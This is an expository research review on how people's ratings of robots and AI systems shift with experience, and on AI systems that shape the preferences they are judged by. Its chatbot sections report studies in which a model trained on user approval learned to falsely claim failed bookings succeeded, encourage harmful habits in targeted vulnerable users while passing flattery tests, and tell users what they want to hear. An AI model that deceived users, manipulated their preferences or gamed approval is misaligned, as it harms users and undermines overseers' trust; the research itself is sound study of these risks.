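Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, did this for robots that tidy and fetch things without being asked. Earlier researchers had tested such robots offline, comparing their actions with a fixed record of what people did on their own. Patel and Chernova instead let a simulated user respond to each action. In one version, a language model decided whether the user would accept the action, undo it, or move the object to where it was needed. In the other, a scripted user followed the recorded routine, skipping steps the robot had already done and fetching objects from wherever it had left them.

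The measure of the robots' performance was an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score rises when a robot's help saves the user a step and falls when the robot misses a chance to help or does something the user has to correct.

| Method | Fixed record | Scripted user | Language-model user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.264 | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.002 |

Both of these earlier methods did well against the fixed record but badly with a user who reacted. With the language-model user, STREAK made more work than it saved, by about 160% of the steps the user would have taken without a robot. Patel and Chernova attribute this to a feedback loop in which a wrong action puts the home into a state the robot has not met before, and the robot makes further mistakes there and then learns from the result. Their own method, which infers the user's goals and stops repeating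 actions the user has rejected, scored 0.388 with the language-model user and 0.452 with the scripted one.

The collapse is strong evidence that a fixed record overstates how useful a robot will be. The exact scores are less certain because they depend on who is simulated. With the same method, changing the simulated user lowered STREAK's score from 0.296 to 0.002. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that their simulated users keep the goals in the original data, that all actions are assumed to take the same effort, and that studies with real people are still needed to test whether the language model reacts as a person would. The scores also measure only saved effort, and the simulation doesn't model users' opinions of the robot.

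The assumptions built into a simulation limit what researchers can learn from it about adaptation. Park and Collins simulated exoskeleton wearers whose skill improved but whose tastes stayed fixed, so their results can't show whether real wearers' tastes change. To study the rating problem, researchers would need simulated people whose skill, standards and wants can each change, and data from real people to set how fast each one does.

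### When the later judgement is the better one

One can object that much of the adaptation treated so far as contamination in the ratings is learning. A newcomer doesn't know that a robot drops full bottles, that a strong push from an exoskeleton becomes comfortable, or that a wide swing at the corner prevents spills. On this view, the experienced user, z₁, is the better judge, and g(π₁, z₀) is an uninformed opinion. The gap of 0.1 would then be correct, because that user has learned that the difference between the two rewards hardly matters.

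This objection is right in some cases. After one session, the students whose robot forgot the household objects rated it about the same as the other students rated theirs. After five sessions, when they had seen it fail, they rated it much lower. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) reports a case where experience favoured the better robots. Participants worked with robots that kept to a fixed plan, reacted to what the person did, or predicted the person's goal, and repeatedly said which they preferred. They preferred the reactive robot to the fixed one and the predictive robots to the reactive one (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and their preference for the predictive robots grew over the trials (p < 0.01). The predictive robots also did better on objective measures, so these participants came to favour the robots that were better.

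Familiarity can raise ratings without any such improvement in judgement. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, researchers placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. People's evaluations fell at first and rose later, and the researchers relate the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something because they are used to it. The later rating is therefore a good guide to whether someone will keep the robot, but a poor one to whether it learned what they wanted.

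If experience makes people better at telling good robots from bad ones, the gap between a right and a wrong reward should grow, as it did for the predictive robots. In the invented example, the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. Learning could still explain this if the two robots' results became equally good once people had the skill to use them, which researchers can check by measuring spills, time or effort. If the stranger's robot still spills more coffee and people have stopped minding, the learning explanation is less plausible.

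A more direct test is to have each group try the other group's robot at the end. People who have learned something true about the task should reach similar conclusions whichever robot they practised with. Suppose those who practised with the stranger's reward rate that robot 5.4 and the robot with their own reward 4.2, while those who practised with their own reward do the reverse. Each group has then adapted to the robot it practised with, and the ratings are little evidence of which reward is right. If both groups prefer the same robot, they have probably learned something about the robots themselves.

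Researchers can also give newcomers the facts without the practice. They could show a newcomer that the wide swing prevents spills and then ask for a rating. If the rating moves most of the way to the experienced user's, information explains most of the change. If it doesn't move, the change must come from skill, which a newcomer can't get from an explanation, or from liking or wanting different things.

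The hardest case is a person who has stopped wanting what the robot can't provide. Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing in light of the options they have, among the possible causes of response shift. An experiment can test whether the preference has changed by restoring the option. If an owner who had given up on neat laundry asks for it again once a robot can fold neatly at the same speed, the owner wanted it all along and the high ratings hid that. If the owner still doesn't care, the preference has changed, and no experiment can settle whether the old preference should count for more than the new one.

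## AI systems that shape the preferences they are judged by

A machine that can influence a person's preferences can earn their approval by doing what they want or by changing what they want. For example, a robot that folds laundry sloppily will suit its owner if it gets them to stop caring about neatness. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model both possibilities mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mainly with chatbots and recommender systems in mind.

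### A reward function that the AI can change

The table-carrying robot plans with a form of Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's current "cognitive state". The rule for change then covers the person as well as the situation:

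T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

When an AI can change a person's preferences, that person can judge the same event differently in different states. If one plan is best by the preferences the person would have in every state they could reach, the AI should follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which state's preferences count before any plan can be called best.

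The state θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. For example, someone may rate a robot's wide swing higher after learning that it prevents spills. This is a change in belief, and Carroll and colleagues would rather not call it a change in reward. Their model allows it to be treated as one because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably tell the two kinds of change apart.

### The conspiracy example

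In their main example, a system chooses content for a man called Bob. At each step it either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's reward for each action depends on his state:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

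One obvious way to score the system is by Bob's state at each moment. Bob is still in his natural state when he sees the first conspiracy theory, so that step scores −100. He is a conspiracy theorist on every later step, so each of those scores 100. Over H steps the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

compared with 10H for doing nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. Over three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

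The system can learn to change Bob's mind without anyone programming it to, because his opinions are part of the world its actions affect, and changing them early leads to higher reward later. If engineers surveyed Bob after ten steps, he would say he was satisfied with the system.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states and can't return from the second. A system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, and plans far enough ahead, will move the person to the second state if the average reward per step there is higher than any it could earn in the first. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over many visits come close to this case, since each click reflects the user's state at the time.

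### Scoring by the person's initial preferences

Scoring every step by the preferences Bob has in his natural state would protect him, because five steps of conspiracy theories would then earn −500 and five steps of doing nothing would earn 50. But this works only if Bob is in his natural state when the system learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring plan is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging those patterns.

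Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike it if he becomes one. A system that maximizes reward under his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 under his new preferences.

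A thought experiment illustrates the difference between the two ways of scoring. A person and a robot make soup in a simulated kitchen, where the person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups on plates. Each job becomes more enjoyable the more the person does it. A soup needs three onions and one plate, so someone who enjoys only adding onions gets three points of enjoyment per soup, and someone who enjoys only delivering plates gets one.

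Suppose the person starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximizes their enjoyment by the preferences they have at each step has a reason to block the plates until they give up and learn to like onions. A robot that maximizes their enjoyment by their initial preferences has a reason to keep them away from the onions, even when adding one would help the team, in case they come to like them. Both robots interfere with the person, who might end up content with either.

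### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. The last column gives the main fault they find in each.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's state at each step | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The whole history, by the person's state at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards influence even over one step |
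| Initial reward | By the person's state at the start | Locks in bad starting preferences and can still change people |
| Natural shifts | By the states the person would have passed through without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the state at each step, but the AI may not alter how the person's preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
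| Myopic reward | By the current step only | Still allows quick forms of influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one state that the designers consider correct | Designers have to know which state is correct, and the system may still push people out of it |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable state must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such plan may be better for one state without being worse for another | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

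A system with myopic reward considers one step at a time, so in Bob's case it would not accept −100 now for a gain later. But it also has no reason to avoid clickbait, which earns a click immediately and loses the user's trust afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" proposes ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". It lets an AI influence people only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences they might have. In the paper's example, this protects Bob from being drawn into conspiracy theories, because showing him even one scores 110 points lower than doing nothing by the preferences he would have without the AI's influence. But ParetoUD can also rule out a change that most people would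 welcome, if it is worse than doing nothing by even one of those sets of preferences.

Final reward most closely matches how developers usually train chatbots with human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. Anything that wins the reader over, including flattery or a confident tone, can raise an answer's score.

### Welcome and unwelcome influence

Carroll and colleagues use Bob's numbers for a second person, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her again the next time she is tired.

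The trainer's decision about Diana and the recommender's decision about Bob are mathematically identical problems, so a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. Many people, however, would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. Under real-time reward, the systems influence both people, and under ParetoUD they influence neither.

One could reply that the −100 must be wrong, because Bob would have given a much lower score if he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. For influence to be the worse choice over 5 steps, he would have to score the first step below −350, and over 100 steps, below −8,900. Carroll and colleagues object that choosing scores this way turns them into strategic votes. If natural Bob can lower his score to block the change, influenced Bob can raise his to get it back, and each would keep adjusting his score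 to override the other.

A better reply is that each case description leaves out something relevant, such as how the change happens. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could ever get people to state everything that matters, especially for a system that many people use for many purposes.

### Which self should count

Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant had soothed her worries about her health in the meantime because worried users are less satisfied, Alice would end up approving of what it did, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

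Experience can make the later self a better judge, as it does for exoskeleton wearers, but this is a weaker reason to trust that self when its knowledge came from the system being evaluated. Alice's earlier self had not been influenced by the assistant, but if that self's preferences always took priority, she could never change her mind.

Some philosophers rely instead on the preferences a person would have if they were calm and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach that state. If they are right, nobody can collect ratings from a person in it.

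People also have preferences about how they change. Diana may have hired the trainer knowing that she would resist it, while Bob never agreed to anything similar. The model can represent this only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can evaluate changes from one state to another. Designers could then ask users in advance which kinds of influence they would accept. This would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but it would not settle Alice's, because she gave an instruction in advance and then withdrew it.

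Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct general answer, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

### Changing the question

People's answers can also change when their preferences haven't. An algorithm that learns from choices needs an assumption about how a person's reward function produces those choices. Many algorithms assume that people pick the clip with more reward, while others assume that they pick the one that shows better decisions.

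Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching a destination ten moves away. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin each time, for a total of 0. In another, it makes three moves towards the destination, for a total of −3. The first clip contains more reward, but the second shows better decisions, because the van can go on to finish with a total of 40 points, compared with only 37 after the first.

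Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do. They taught participants the point values in a delivery game and asked them to compare clips. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

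The question about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards the assumption that people choose the clip with more reward (p < 0.05), though the effect was small. The question about decision-making moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but not significantly. Training people to apply either rule had a clearer effect (p < 0.01 for both). In another version of the game, tunnels moved the van to random places, and a question designed to fit one assumption significantly shifted answers towards a different one.

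Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Since everyone had learned the same point values, the most plausible reading of their results is that they did so. Researchers who compare approval before and after a month with an AI system should therefore word their questions identically both times, or they may mistake the effect of different wording for a change in people's preferences.

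### Training a chatbot on users' approval

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their influence deliberately. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to influence people if trained only to win their approval. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

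The model had already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to please users. It encouraged simulated users with a drug habit when they wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In a further test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. An average approval score would not reveal the problem either, because the other 98% of users had no reason to disapprove.

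The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often worked better, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of travelling.

Most of these behaviours exploited weaknesses that the simulated users had from the start, or misled them about facts. The setting closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers programmed those who tried it to enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users tried it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. Their study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how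 many real people would respond this way.

### Flattery and real users

Later studies used human participants. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

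Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects of such flattery. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The figures compare the flattering AI with the critical one.

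| Measure | Imagined dispute | Live chat about a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

All these differences were significant (p < 0.001). But the comparison chatbot was instructed to find the person's behaviour morally unacceptable, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned more than a taste for flattery. A chatbot that laid out both sides might have scored as well as the flattering one.

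People rated the chatbots after the conversation, when the flattering one had already made its users surer that they were right. Someone convinced of that will naturally think an AI that agreed with them judged well. These users described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. Having people with no part in the conflict rate the same transcripts would help show how much of the approval came from the persuasion.

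The experiments lasted one session and measured what people intended to do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that Claude might be undermining a user's own judgement, for example by confirming a false belief, passing moral verdicts on the user's behalf, or scripting personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

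Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received more thumbs-ups than the baseline. But approval fell below the baseline when there was evidence that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. Some people who had sent messages the chatbot had written regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them.

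A check that relies on approval ratings can detect harm that the person notices, such as a message that ruins a relationship. It is much less likely to detect a changed belief, because the person now judges the conversation by that belief, as Bob does.

Users who click a thumbs-up may differ from those who don't, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so the data don't include any regret users felt later. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case their high ratings would be sincere.

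### Assistants that track changing preferences

Some designers treat changing preferences as a practical problem and build systems to keep up with them. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. It asks before acting when its notes don't cover a request, and revises them if the user corrects it afterwards.

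The researchers tested the assistant on simulated household tasks with 40 users and simulated online shopping with 20. It first learned each user's preferences. They then replaced every user's profile with a changed one, so that someone who used to like Coke might now want Sprite. After another period of learning, they tested the assistant without any feedback.

| Version of the assistant | Household tasks done correctly after the change | Shopping tasks done correctly after the change |
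|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Accepts corrections afterwards | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Both | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, the version that only asked questions did worse than the one with no notes. Once it had recorded that someone liked Coke, it was no longer uncertain, so it kept bringing Coke without asking. Corrections solved this because users give them whether or not the assistant is uncertain.

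The method cannot distinguish drift that the assistant caused from any other kind. Suppose the assistant keeps bringing Sprite by mistake and the user comes to like it. The notes will then correctly list Sprite as a preference, but they won't show how it developed. If the user merely gets tired of correcting the assistant, the notes will list the same preference even though the user doesn't have it.

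The experiments could not reveal either problem, because the researchers changed the profiles themselves and the assistant's actions could not affect them. Liang and colleagues also count an error whenever an action differs from what the user wants at that moment, which is a form of real-time scoring. Their assistant doesn't plan to change anyone's tastes, but a more capable one trained to minimize these errors could do so by making its users easier to please.

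Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference between how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. An experiment can estimate such a difference by randomly assigning people to systems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses such a design. People had 20 daily sessions with an AI that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them, to varying degrees. The researchers then compared the day-by-day trend in preferences between the two conditions.

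People's preferences may drift over 20 days for many reasons, but random assignment makes those reasons equally likely in each group. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference between the groups' trends to the AI's behaviour. To estimate the whole effect of having an assistant, they would also need a group that didn't use one.

### How far the parallel with robots holds

Robots and chatbots share a problem in that people give their approval after the machine has had a chance to influence them. The bottle-clearing robot's penalty for disagreement disappears if its user comes to agree with its choice, much as Bob stops objecting once he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

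The evidence from robots, though, is mostly about changes in people's strategy and skill, and most of it comes from short sessions. In the table and bottle experiments, the robot also had its goal from the start, so it had no incentive to shift people's preferences to match a wrongly learned goal.

The ratings are also used differently. Nikolaidis and colleagues used people's trust ratings to compare robots, and the robots did not learn from them. When a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-ups, any influence on users that raised approval can become more common in the next version. A home robot that retrained itself on its owner's approval would have the same incentive to influence its owner, and months in which to do so.

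People can also check a robot's work more easily than a chatbot's advice. The owner of the coffee robot can see whether there is coffee on the laptop, whatever they now think of the robot. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel has no such test, and the person best able to correct them may be the one they quarreled with, to whom they have just decided not to apologize.
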